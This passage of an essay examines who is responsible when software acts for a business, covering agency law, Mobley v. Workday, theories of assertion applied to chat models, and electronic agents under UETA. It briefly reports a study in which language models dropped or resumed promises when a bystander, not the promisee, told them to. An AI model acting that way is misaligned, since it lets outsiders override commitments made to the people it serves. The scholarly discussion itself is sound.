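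Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, considers self-driving cars and military robots. He grants them fairly sophisticated forms of agency but denies that they act independently of human beings. People start, supervise and manage them, so he describes what they do as a collaboration between humans and a robot. The machine's part is to pursue a goal within a limited domain while people remain in charge, which existing software can do. On this view, the question after an accident is which of the humans involved is most responsible.

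"Collaboration" may be the wrong word. People who carry a sofa upstairs together share an aim, and each knows that the other shares it. If a car has no such knowledge, it is an instrument rather than a partner, and the person in charge of it is responsible for it as they would be for any other instrument. This objection seems right, although it changes the explanation more than the result, since people are responsible on both views.

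A greater difficulty is that Nyholm's account relies on supervision, which companies often hope to avoid by installing a chat model. A shop that reads a sample of transcripts every week is managing the system to some extent. But if the shop has not checked the system since switching it on, its responsibility has to rest on the decision to leave the system running unwatched.

### Whether handing over a task hands over responsibility

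None of these accounts supports the tempting idea that a shop can get rid of responsibility by giving the job to an agent. The flaw in that idea is easier to see when the argument is split into steps. In these steps, X is whoever or whatever the shop uses to answer customers.

1. The shop handed the task of answering customers to X.
2. X is an agent.
3. When an agent carries out a task, what it does is its own act and not the act of whoever gave it the task.
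4. Only the one whose act it was is responsible for the result.
5. Therefore X, and not the shop, is responsible for the wrong answer.

Suppose X is the clerk, an employee. The first two premises are true, but the third is false. Typing the reply was the clerk's act, and it also completed the shop's act of replying. We sometimes mark the difference in ordinary language, as when Ludwig says of a proxy at a house sale, "He signs the documents, but I sell the house." The fourth premise is false too, because more than one party can be responsible for the same result. *Proxy Responsibility* (2026) examines the basis for holding principals and proxies responsible for what each contributes.

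The argument still partly holds in the clerk's case. If he knew that the period was 30 days and wrote 90 out of spite, most of the moral blame is his, though the shop may still have to pay. Blame can also shift from the person who acts to the person who gives the orders. Hobbes held that when an actor has already agreed to obey and the author commands something wrong, the author does the wrong and the actor does not. Many people today would think this excuses the actor too easily.

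Next, suppose the delegate is a guide dog and the task is to lead its owner through the shop. The dog is an agent by most of the criteria that a sheepdog meets. It even has some discretion, since trainers teach guide dogs to disobey a command to go forward when a car is coming. The dog knocks over $400 worth of glasses on its way down an aisle. The third premise is more plausible here, because the dog knocked over the glasses and the owner did not. But the fourth premise would then make the dog responsible, which is absurd. Whether anyone should pay depends on matters such as how the owner handled the dog, how well the school trained it, and how close to the edge the shop had stacked the glasses, none of which is settled by the dog's being an agent.

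The argument about the chat model depends on the meaning of "agent", and no single meaning makes all its premises true. The second premise may be true in the computing sense, since software companies routinely call such systems agents. It may also be true in some philosophical senses. In those senses the model's acts might be its own, but the example of the dog shows that acting for a goal is not enough to make something responsible. In the legal sense the third premise is false, because the law treats an agent's authorised acts as the principal's. Air Canada suggested something like this argument about its website's chatbot in Moffatt v. Air Canada, a 2024 Canadian case, and lost.

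### What makes someone an agent in law

US lawyers usually begin with the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow, though it is not a statute. Under section 1.01, agency arises when one person, the principal, shows assent to another person, the agent, acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The relationship is *fiduciary*, meaning that the agent owes the principal loyalty and must not use the position for private gain. The principal need not watch every step but must be able to give instructions that the agent has a duty to follow.

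Under section 1.02, agency exists only if those elements are present, whatever the parties call the arrangement in their contract or the trade calls it.

Whether someone is an agent matters because agents can change their principal's legal position. An agent can leave a principal owing money to someone the principal has never met. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, draw attention to this power alongside consent and control. The law limits this power through two kinds of authority.

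An agent has *actual authority* to do something if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes, given what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the agent to do it. If the shop tells the clerk in writing never to promise more than 30 days, he has no actual authority to promise 90.

*Apparent authority* exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. The shop gave the clerk a badge and put him behind a desk marked "Returns". A customer who hears him promise to accept returns for 90 days has no reason to suspect that a private memo limits his authority, so the promise can bind the shop. If he promises to accept returns for 40 years, the customer should doubt his authority, and apparent authority does not cover the promise.

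Hobbes put the risk on the outsider who didn't know the limits of an agent's authority, but apparent authority puts much of it on the principal, who chose the agent and could have made those limits known.

When an agent goes beyond both kinds of authority, the promise does not bind the principal unless the principal later approves, or *ratifies*, it. The other party may still have a claim against the agent, who implicitly guaranteed the authority by claiming to have it. So Hobbes's rule about pretended authority survives in modern law. For harm that does not depend on an agreement, such as injuries, an employer is generally liable for what employees do wrongly in the course of their work, even against instructions. The employee is also liable, so the injured person can sue both.

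Actual authority depends on what the agent believes, so it makes no sense for a thermostat or a returns table, and it is doubtful for a chat model. Apparent authority fits software more easily because it depends only on what the shop did and what the customer reasonably believed. A shop that puts a chat window on its returns page, under its own logo, seems to be telling customers that they can rely on the answers, much as it does when it gives someone a badge and a desk.

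### Why programs are not legal agents

The American Law Institute nevertheless does not count computer programs as agents. Section 1.04 of its Restatement defines a person, roughly, as an individual, an organisation or another entity with the legal capacity to hold rights and owe duties. Comment e explains that only a person can be a principal or an agent, and describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the consequences for the user are the same as when any other instrument malfunctions. UNCITRAL has likewise rejected a comparison between automated systems and human sales agents.

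This exclusion depends on legal status and has little to do with what programs can do. A corporation can be an agent even though it has no mind apart from the people in it. A 12-year-old may be unable to make a fully binding contract for herself but can generally make one for a principal. A chat model that passed every philosophical test for agency would therefore remain an instrument until a legislature or court gave it rights and duties.

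The comment's treatment of malfunctions already covers much of what makes chat models seem new. When a chat model invents a returns period, neither its maker nor the shop anticipated that sentence, but under the comment that makes no difference. The comment's sentence calling programs instrumentalities does, however, begin with "at present", and *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* argues that increasingly autonomous systems will test the Institute's definition of a person.

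### Treating programs as agents anyway

Some lawyers would still apply agency law to programs. Ian Kerr, a Canadian law professor who wrote about electronic commerce from the late 1990s, thought a program's lack of consent was not much of an obstacle. An agent's consent matters because the agent takes on duties to the principal, but disputes over online sales are between the principal and the customer, so the program's duties are not at issue. It should therefore be enough that the person who set the program going gave it authority in some way. Kerr did not want programs to become legal persons. If they did, a shop could escape liability by replying that some other "person" had made the offer.

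Chopra and White's *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* develops a theory of legal agency for programs "with or without legal personality". Agency without personality has an ugly precedent in Roman slaves, who were not legal persons but could bind their masters in some dealings. This approach is attractive because it lets courts hold a shop responsible for some of what its program says, rather than all or none of it. If the program is just a tool, the shop seems to answer for everything it produces, including a promise to sell a $400 coffee machine for $1. If the program has authority, a court can ask how far that authority went and what a reasonable customer would have believed about it. The shop would then probably have to honour the 90 days, but not the $1 price.

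Chopra and White also argue for the legal personhood of artificial agents. A program with that status could presumably hold money or insurance, which would supply the second party that Hobbes's rules require. Kerr's worry would then become a practical one, because a shop could give the program only $50 and tell customers to sue the program instead of the shop.

Anthony Bellia, an American law professor, objected in *Contracting with Electronic Agents* (2001) that agency requires the consent of both sides and that a program cannot consent. He is right about the definition, but Kerr could accept this and still propose that courts borrow only the part of agency law that deals with outsiders. It is less clear whether that part works on its own. When a human agent exceeds all authority, the customer can seek compensation from the agent. If courts borrow the limits on the shop's liability without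 that remedy, they protect the shop and leave the customer with the loss.

Eliza Mik, another contract scholar, thinks there was never a problem to solve. In *From Automation to Autonomy* (2020) she argues that computers remain tools, however sophisticated they become, and that their autonomy does not affect whether their operators have made a contract. Courts generally judge a party's conduct by how it would appear to a reasonable person, not by what the party intended, so a shop that lets a system make offers appears to be making them itself. Treating the system as a tool does not bind the shop to every absurd offer, because a customer who knows that a price must be a mistake generally cannot hold the seller to it.

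Mik has the stronger argument on contracts. The questions about reasonable belief that make agency law attractive are already part of contract law, so courts can consider them without deciding whether the chat model is an agent. Agency law also covers the relationship between a program and the person it works for. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer scientists have studied incomplete instructions closely, as lawyers have, but have neglected loyalty and the position of third parties. Loyalty is a difficulty for a shop's chat model because it follows both the shop's instructions and its provider's training, and neither the shop nor the customer can easily tell whose interests prevail when they conflict.

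Kolt (2026) uses agency law and the economic theory of principals and agents to analyse problems of this kind, including the agent's discretion and the information it may have that its principal lacks. He also shows that the usual remedies have limits. A shop can offer a clerk a bonus for accuracy or watch him work for an afternoon, but it is not obvious what would serve as a bonus for a chat model, and a supervisor can hardly keep up with thousands of conversations a day. Desai and Riedl also take problems from agency law and ask how computer science could solve them. One can use agency law this way, as a list of problems to look for, without giving any program the legal status of an agent.

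### Mobley v. Workday

A judge in a US employment case has accepted that a software supplier may be an "agent". Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use software from Workday, and that all of them turned him down. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability.

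Federal discrimination law covers employers and their agents. According to Mondaq, Mobley argued that Workday was liable as an employment agency, as an agent of the employers, or as an indirect employer. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the employment-agency theory but allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was an agent. She reasoned that an employer cannot escape liability by delegating a traditional function such as hiring, and that whoever takes over that function can be liable too. Workday could qualify as an agent because, in words that KMK Law quotes, "its tools are alleged to perform a traditional hiring function", namely rejecting some candidates and recommending others.

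Law and the Workplace (2024) reports that Lin contrasted this with spreadsheet software. If an employer lists applicants in a spreadsheet, sorts them by age and deletes everyone over 50, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its product takes no part in determining whom to hire. The difference lies in the task the employer delegated, not in how advanced the software is. A crude rule that automatically rejected everyone over 50 could perform a hiring function, but a very capable language model that only corrected the spelling in job advertisements would not.

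The agent in this reasoning is Workday, the company, which can sign contracts, appear in court and pay damages. Workday uses its software to do what the employers allegedly delegated to it. The ruling does not make a program anyone's agent, so it is consistent with the American Law Institute's comment. It also counts against the argument that delegation moves responsibility away from the person who delegates, because treating Workday as an agent gives applicants an additional company to sue. The employers' own liability was not before the court. The ruling interprets discrimination statutes, though, so a customer complaining about a returns period could not simply rely on it.

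Although the case began in 2023, it is still at an early stage. In May 2025 the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss most of the amended claims. One of these claims is that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs, such as employment gaps. Workday says that its tools consider only qualifications and make no hiring decisions.

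More than 15,000 people have now joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the court on 10 November 2026 to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' wider class actions, which could cover millions of applicants. Workday says that it is a software vendor that made none of the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also argues that a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent, because each customer turns on and configures the features and the customer's own recruiters decide whom to reject.

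That last argument has some force under Lin's test. An employer that lets the software reject applicants automatically has delegated more than an employer whose recruiters read every application and glance at a score. Workday could therefore be an agent for one customer and a toolmaker for another, even though both use the same product. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

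## Whether a machine's output is anyone's assertion

An applicant rejected by a hiring tool loses a chance at the job whether or not anybody believes the rejection email. The shop's reply about returns, by contrast, harmed the customer only because the customer believed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines *asserting* something as claiming that it is the case. Whoever falsely claimed that returns were open for 90 days is an obvious person to blame, but when the reply comes from software, it can be hard to find anyone who made the claim.

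### What asserting takes

On one view, an assertion expresses a belief. The speaker may not have the belief, since liars make assertions, but must present themselves as having it. This explains why, as the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in 1942, it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Both halves could be true, but the first presents the speaker as believing that it is raining and the second denies this. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assertion and Belief* that the absurdity disappears if a pupil reads the first half aloud from a worksheet and adds the second as her own comment. In a sense she said that it was raining, but she didn't assert it.

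A returns table has no beliefs to express, but it is less clear whether a chat model does. Zheng and colleagues tested 12 language models on 200 sentences of Moore's kind. The models mostly found the sentences odd, but accepted them more often when the speaker was reading from a worksheet, by 40 percentage points on average, or 53 when the models reasoned before answering. When asked what they would say in a speaker's position, the models went by the speaker's belief, even when it conflicted with the speaker's evidence. But when they had to work out what someone else's sentence revealed, they allowed for speakers who, according to the models' own earlier answers, would never have said it. Some models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement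 on speakers. Their results are therefore a poor basis for treating "90 days" as the expression of a belief.

Other philosophers define assertion by the commitment the speaker takes on. In an example from *What Might Machines Mean?* (Green and Michel 2022), someone who asserts that Dodoma is the capital of Tanzania becomes committed to the truth of that claim. Other people can then accuse the speaker of error if it is false, and of something worse if it was a lie. *Commitment Accounts of Assertion* (Shapiro 2018) compares two versions of this view. In the version associated with C. S. Peirce, the speaker accepts liability for being wrong, while in the version associated with Robert Brandom, the speaker accepts a duty to give reasons if challenged.

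Chat models imitate Brandom's version well. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, point out that the models defend what they have written, explain it, and withdraw it when shown that it is wrong. Peirce's version is harder for them, because a model has nothing to lose. Commitments are also made to particular people, and only those people can release the speaker, which current models are bad at tracking. In a simulated workplace, *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that smaller models kept promises even after the promisee had released them, while larger ones dropped a promise when anyone said they could. Nearly all of the models took a promise up again when a bystander told them to. Giving the models the rule and a record of each promise helped, so this weakness may be temporary.

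A third view defines assertion by a rule. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017), the rule in the version that has had the most attention is to assert only what one knows. A clerk who guesses the returns period has still made an assertion, though a bad one, because the rule applies to the clerk, much as a footballer who commits a foul is still playing football. A thermometer that shows 50 degrees in a warm room needs repairing, but it has not broken any rule about honesty.

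### Adopting words

The clerk's email is an assertion on all three views. He presented himself as believing that returns were open for 90 days, he became answerable for that claim, and he broke the knowledge rule, since nobody can know something false. The number came from software, but the assertion is still his because he adopted the number.

People were adopting other people's words long before software. An essay from the Theopolis Institute, a Christian organisation, gives two old examples. A letter drafted by a bishop's secretary binds the bishop, and a contract copied out by a clerk binds the merchant. The bishop and the merchant did little of the writing, but each accepted the words and let them go out as his own. The pupil with the worksheet did not do this, and neither does an actor on stage or an employee who pastes a chat model's answer into a message to his manager and asks "Is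 this right?"

The suggested "90" is nobody's assertion until the clerk accepts it. Before then, it is part of an unsent draft that only the clerk, the person who might assert it, can see. A suggestion also succeeds by matching what the writer wanted to type, whereas an assertion about the returns period has to match the actual period. If the clerk had wrongly remembered the period as 90 days, "90" would have been an excellent suggestion. Search suggestions are more troublesome, because someone who types a name and sees "fraud" beside it may come to believe something about that person without accepting the suggestion. Courts have had to decide whether such a suggestion counts as a statement and, if so, of what.

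Even after someone sends a machine's output, it can be unclear whether they have adopted it. Suppose the clerk sent the email unread. On the commitment view, he adopted the number, as someone who signs a contract without reading it generally takes on its terms. On the belief view, this is less clear, because he had no opinion about a number he never saw. At most, he presented himself as believing whatever was in the email.

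It is even harder to tell when silence counts as adopting an output. If the shop's manager reads the chat model's "90 days" in a transcript the next morning and has done nothing by lunch, she has probably not adopted it. But if she does nothing for a month while other customers get the same answer, it begins to look as if she has.

### A sentence set up in advance

Nobody at the shop saw the returns program's message, so nobody accepted it, but perhaps someone had already asserted it. Green and Michel treat writing and recordings as records of speech acts that people have performed. A phone's owner asserts that she is on holiday when she records her voicemail greeting, and the phone asserts nothing when it plays the greeting. So the programmer might have asserted the shop's returns policy when she wrote the code.

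The person who wrote the template didn't assert that the item could be returned within 90 days, because she wrote only "You may return this item within __ days", which is neither true nor false until a number is filled in. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, gives the similar example of a drive-through sign that shows each motorist which number customer they are. Nickel thinks the sign contributes too little to count as the message's author. Whoever typed 90 into the returns table came closer to asserting something, since an entry in the table represents a fact about the product. But that person was filling in a form for the shop's own use and meant to type 30.

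The shop is a better candidate than the programmer. It adopted the output in advance when it combined the template with the table and arranged for the result to go out under its name, much as someone who signs a blank cheque lets another person fill in the amount. The programmer may have left the company years ago, or may work for a firm that sells the same program to 100 shops, in which case it is implausible that she is telling all their customers when to return a kettle.

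This assumes that a shop can assert things. Tollefsen (2019), in *Can Groups Assert That P?*, asks whether an institution's statement is the act of its spokesperson, its members or the institution itself, and says that the answer depends partly on what assertion is. The shop most easily counts as asserting something on the commitment view, because it can give reasons, correct mistakes and pay refunds. The belief view is harder to apply, because everyone at the shop who had thought about the matter believed that the period was 30 days, and so the message expressed a belief that nobody there had. On the rule view, much depends on whether a shop can know things. We do say that a company knew about a fault in its brakes, and if we mean this literally, the shop was subject to the rule and broke it.

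### Whether the chat model asserts anything

No person wrote the chat model's reply or read it before the customer did. If it was an assertion, either the model made it or the shop made it through the model.

Freiman and Miller (2018), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, allow that machines assert, in their own way. An announcement over an airport loudspeaker is an assertion if an employee makes it. If a computer makes the same announcement, passengers hear the same thing and learn from it for the same reason, so Freiman and Miller see no good reason not to call it an assertion too. They call the computer's version *quasi-testimony*, meaning output that is designed to resemble testimony and meets a standard similar to the one we apply to people. One difference they listed between machines and human speakers is that machines follow scripts and cannot easily change the subject, which is still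 true of the returns program but not of today's chat models.

The word "meets" causes a problem. If the standard is truth, the false reply about 90 days was not quasi-testimony, whereas a false statement by the clerk is still an assertion. If the standard is being right most of the time, the reply may qualify, but a reading from a decent thermometer may qualify too.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for asserters, meant to exclude thermometers. An asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A language model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement, because the function of its outputs is to be likely. Further training for correct answers may change that, but Butlin and Viebahn think such models still fail the second. Sanctions require that people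 keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough reports. People track its credibility and it responds, but losing credibility isn't bad for it. Similarly, users can press a thumbs-down button under a chat model's reply, and developers can use this to retrain the model, but this isn't bad for the model unless it has interests we don't know about.

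Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, also denies that present models assert, but for a moral reason. Almotahari argues that in a successful assertion, the speaker considers what the listener wants to find out and tries to get it right for them. This is a form of respect, and in a joint activity we owe respect to those who show it to us. We owe language models no such respect, so they cannot be showing it to us. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and argue that a model's sentences have no literal meaning, because models lack the intentions that meaning requires. Even if they are right, any English speaker would read the reply as giving 90 days, and the customer acted on that reading.

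Williams and Bayne think it is a mistake to ask for a yes-or-no answer to whether chat models make assertions. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did after a day of looking at animals is doing something very like asserting, though she may only half understand the word and has little idea what her listener knows. Chat models are also partway to asserting, with a different mixture of abilities. They explain and retract what they say, and seem to grasp some concepts through their connections with other concepts. In experiments that Williams and Bayne describe, researchers found patterns of activity inside models that tracked whether a statement was true, and by shifting those patterns they made the models treat false statements as true. But models' reasoning about other people's minds was brittle. Williams and Bayne therefore call chat models *proto-asserters*. Marsili similarly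 argues, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, that machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different extents.

Green and Michel doubt that anyone can promise or assert something "in part". They disagree with Williams and Bayne less than it seems, because Williams and Bayne are describing a speaker's abilities, while Green and Michel are describing a single act. A child can be halfway to being someone who makes promises without having half promised to tidy her room.

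Proto-assertion is probably the best description of what a chat model does, but that description is little use to the customer. If a toddler in the shop had shouted "ninety days!", nobody would hold the toddler to it, and the shop could reasonably say that the customer should have asked a member of staff. The chat model is different because the shop put it there to answer questions.

### Whether the shop asserts it through the model

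Nickel explains machine speech with the example of a child on an errand. Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to the shop to buy whole wheat flour and leaves the details to her because he doesn't remember the brands or the price. Lisa has to be able to speak, but the purchase is Bart's, and anyone who wants to know why he bought that flour should ask him.

Nickel gives machines a real part in this arrangement as *speech actants*, which originate messages and do not merely transmit them. When he wrote in 2013, for example, Google Maps could already give driving directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that perhaps no human had ever considered. A speech actant has to contribute to the content and deliver it actively, and usually has to be sensitive to relevance and evidence. Its message must also be capable of insincerity. Nickel thinks a machine's message can meet this condition too, for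 example if a coffee company pays engineers to make a navigation system misstate the fastest route so that drivers pass its stores. That insincerity surely belongs to the people, though, which fits Nickel's main conclusion that the machine supplies the words but ultimate responsibility lies with "persons or companies, or with nobody at all".

Nickel saw how a company might exploit the last possibility. An airline's automated ticket seller might use prices that leave out a recent rise, and the airline might then say that the agreed prices never reflected its intentions. Nickel answers that law and convention will partly settle when a computer speaks and for whom. This is sensible, but we wanted to find out who asserted the 90 days so that we would know who was responsible. On Nickel's view, we have to decide who is responsible before we can say whose assertion it was.

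Green and Michel also treat machines as proxies. They lower the mental requirements by replacing intentions with *objectives*, which they think a system could have without being conscious. Löhr, in a later reply, quotes them as saying that language systems perform speech acts "on behalf of the engineers who designed them". This seems wrong for the shop's chat model, whose engineers may never have heard of the shop. Their example of a police department that uses software to issue traffic fines is better. The department adopts the fines in advance by implicitly endorsing whatever the system sends out, an attitude that Williams and Bayne call "blanket endorsement".

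Williams and Bayne have two objections to proxy accounts. The first is that people who talk to a general-purpose chatbot are usually not dealing with anyone in particular, so there is no principal. That is a fair point about a student who asks a chatbot about the French Revolution, but it doesn't apply to the shop. The second, which they take from Butlin and Viebahn, is a dilemma. If a proxy reads out a script, only the principal asserts anything, but a chat model has no script. If a proxy works out for itself what to say, it makes its own assertions about what the principal thinks. The chat model would then need all the abilities whose absence made us look for a principal.

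The dilemma is a good argument against calling the chat model a proxy in the full sense. It is a weaker argument against the claim that the shop asserted something, because people can commit themselves through things that are not proxies, as the king does with his seal. On the commitment view, the shop arguably asserted the 90 days by inviting customers to ask the model questions and presenting the replies as answers. On the belief view, it is hard to see how the shop asserted this, since the reply did not come from anyone's belief. The rule view agrees with the commitment view here, provided that the shop was the speaker.

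Even on the commitment view, the shop adopts a chat model's answers less fully than the returns program's, because it could have read every number in the table but could not have read in advance every sentence a chat model might write. Many businesses also print a line under the chat window saying that answers may contain mistakes, which looks like an attempt to publish the answers without adopting them. That might work for a question about which kettle is quietest, but it is much less convincing for the shop's own returns policy, especially if the chat window is the only place to ask.

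Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that proxy accounts fail for a different reason. He accepts that someone who orders chocolate through Alexa has bought it from Amazon. But he imagines a future Alexa that holds conversations and spends its first year learning its owner's habits. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at 6 pm and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no defect, because the product is supposed to make mistakes while it learns. Alexa seems to owe the owner an explanation, but Alexa can't owe anyone anything, and Löhr thinks Amazon doesn't owe one either. So nobody has to answer to this particular person, which is a different gap from having nobody to make amends to society for a harm. He concludes that we must either broaden our idea of responsibility to include chatbots, which he prefers, or accept that they do not really speak.

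Löhr is right that assertions and promises create duties to particular people, which is easy to forget in a discussion about who pays. But Amazon's inability to predict a particular mistake does not show that it owes nothing for it. A shop can't predict the mistakes of a trainee on its returns desk either, and customers still expect an apology for a wrong answer, even when inexperience explains it. Löhr's example also depends on a buyer who accepted a year of mistakes when he bought the device, while the shop's customer never agreed to accept any.

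### Relying on what nobody asserted

Even if nobody asserted the 90 days, the customer was not necessarily foolish to believe it. People learn the time from clocks and the temperature from thermometers, which assert nothing. Almotahari borrows a distinction between *informants*, who tell us things, and *indicators*, from which we can learn things, and suggests that language models might be indicators. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, similarly argues that we only make believe that chatbots talk to us but can gain knowledge from them as we do from measuring devices. Nickel agrees that we may learn from a machine that cannot vouch for what it says.

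People can rely on an informant partly because the speaker is willing to answer for the claim, but to rely on an indicator they need some reason to think it is accurate. Clocks are nearly always right, and people can check them against other clocks. Chat models are less consistently accurate, and their errors are harder to notice because they are phrased confidently. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a model that writes "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to anyone's calendar. The sentence has the form of a claim to knowledge and encourages people to turn up at three, but it isn't based on any information about the meeting.

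The customer had a better reason to believe the statement than the model's track record, because people can reasonably assume that a shop has checked what it offers as a guide to its own rules. The same statement from a general-purpose chatbot with no connection to the shop would have been worth checking.

A slow station clock can make a railway responsible in the same way. Suppose a passenger misses the last train because the clock is ten minutes slow. Nobody told her that it was 9.50 when it was really 10. But the railway hung the clock where passengers would use it, and if the staff had known for a week that it was slow, she can fairly blame them. If it had only just gone wrong, she probably can't. Someone who provides an instrument has to answer for how they chose it, maintained it and encouraged others to use it, whereas someone who asserts something has to answer for its being false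 even if they were careful.

Whether the shop asserted the 90-day deadline affects what its customer can complain about. If it did, the customer can complain that the shop said one thing and did another. If nobody asserted it, the complaint has to be that the shop supplied a bad source of information and invited people to trust it, and then it matters what the customer lost by trusting it. A customer who was happy with the item until day 50 lost nothing by believing the reply, because the real deadline had already passed by then.

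## Rule-based programs: electronic agents in UETA and the UN Convention

Courts held businesses to the output of their machines long before philosophers asked whether a computer could assert anything. Judges needed no special statute because they treated the machine as part of what its owner was doing. From the late 1990s, lawmakers wrote much the same approach into electronic commerce laws, mainly with rule-based programs in mind.

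### A ticket machine and an insurer's computer

In Thornton v. Shoe Lane Parking, a 1971 English Court of Appeal case, Francis Thornton drove up to the entrance of a London car park, where a light changed from red to green and a machine pushed out a ticket. The ticket mentioned conditions displayed inside the building, one of which excluded the company's liability for injuries to customers. Thornton was seriously injured in an accident when he came back for his car. The company relied on that condition to deny liability, but it lost the case.

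Lord Denning, one of the three judges, thought that the offer came earlier when a machine issued the ticket. Someone who buys a ticket from a clerk can, at least in theory, read it and hand it back, but a motorist at an automatic barrier cannot. "He may protest to the machine, even swear at it", Denning wrote, but he is already committed. In Denning's view, the owner of a machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready for business, and Thornton accepted by driving up to the entrance, so the words on the ticket came too late to change the contract. The other two judges decided for Thornton because the company had not done enough to draw his attention to the condition. Nobody at the company had known that Thornton was there, but none of the judges thought that this prevented a contract.

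In State Farm v. Bockhorst (1972), a US federal appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had reinstated by mistake. A driver had let his car insurance lapse and then had an accident. When he paid afterwards, State Farm's computer reinstated the policy so that it covered the accident. State Farm argued that holding it to the reinstatement would show a distaste for modern business practices. The court disagreed and wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." It traced the reinstatement to errors and oversights by State Farm's own people, and thought it irrelevant that an "unimaginative mechanical device" had done the processing.

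Denning based responsibility on how the company had presented the machine to the public, while the American court based it on the role of the people who had programmed the computer and fed it information. Either approach works for the shop's returns table, but Denning's is easier to apply if a chat model invents a returns period. The shop has certainly presented the model to customers as a source of answers, but it is hard to find an employee whose instruction or oversight produced that number.

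### Electronic agents under section 2(6)

The main American statute on the subject is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. It binds nobody until a state enacts it. The drafters explain what they meant in official comments that accompany the text.

Section 2(6) of UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means used independently to start an action, or to respond to electronic records or performances, at least partly without an individual's review or action. The shop's ordering program clearly fits this definition. One night it counts the kettles, finds 19, and emails the supplier an order for 100 at $30 each. Nobody at the shop sees the order before it goes. The drafters give the example of a carmaker's computer that sends an order when stock information falls within preset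 limits, and a supplier's computer that confirms the order and processes the shipment.

The returns program is an electronic agent for the same reason, but autocomplete is not, at least when the clerk reads the email before sending it. A chat model that answers customers unsupervised fits the definition as well as the ordering program does, because the definition depends on whether a person reviews what the software does, not on how it works.

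The drafters thought of these programs as tools, even though they called them "electronic agents". That term had already caught on, and the Commissioners comment that "it is limited to a tool function". They explain that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results, since the tool has no volition of its own. They acknowledge that this kind of tool is unusual because, once somebody has activated it, it can deal with other people or their programs without that person's further attention.

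The Act assumes that a program can perform only within its preset programming. But its drafters thought that artificial intelligence might, within the Act's useful life, produce programs able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically". Such programs might learn from experience, modify their own instructions and even devise new ones. If that happened, the drafters suggested, courts could interpret the definition of "electronic agent" to recognise the new capabilities.

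It is not clear what that interpretation would change. A court could use the remark to confirm that a program which learns is still an electronic agent, so its user remains bound. Or it could decide that such a program no longer fits the definition because it is more than a mere tool, in which case the user's responsibility would need some other basis. The first reading fits the Act better, because the Act's purpose is to remove obstacles to electronic business and section 2(6) does not require the programming to be preset. Volition appears only in the comment, as a reason for the rule. Someone could doubt that reason for a chat model and still think that a shop which uses a program for its own benefit should be responsible for the orders the program sends.

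### Whose order it is

Under section 9(a), an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. This looks circular, because the hard part is to know when a program's output counts as somebody's act. The drafters' answer is in three examples of a purchase order sent under a person's name:

- The person types the name herself in an email.
- Her employee types it, with her authority.
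- Her computer sends the order, because someone has programmed it to order goods when it receives stock information within certain limits.

All three orders are hers, just as they would have been on paper. The drafters group the employee and the computer together here, but still call the employee a human agent and the computer a tool.

The Commissioners admit that the rule may seem to state the obvious. They say it ensures that nobody ascribes the record to the machine instead of the person "operating or programing" it. That "or" is awkward in the kettle example, because a software company may have written the program that the shop operates, and it would be absurd to say that the software company had ordered 100 kettles. The preface to the Act is clearer. It says that the actions of machines that people have programmed and used bind "the user of the machine", which here is the shop.

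Suppose the supplier sues for $3,000 and the shop replies that a hacker sent the order. The supplier can point to anything that links the order to the shop, such as an identification number, a password or the pattern of earlier orders. The order was not the shop's act if a hacker sent it, but it was if the program sent it because an employee had miscounted the kettles.

Even if the kettle order is attributed to the shop, section 9(b) leaves its effect to the context, any agreement between the parties and other law. Attribution therefore doesn't settle whether the order is an offer, an acceptance, or an accidental duplicate that the supplier should have queried.

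### A contract with nobody awake

Suppose a supplier's computer confirms an order from a shop's program at two in the morning. Under section 14(1) of UETA, the two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or what terms resulted. If an employee of the supplier instead reads the order at nine and accepts it, section 14(2) applies, and the shop's program and the employee can form the contract.

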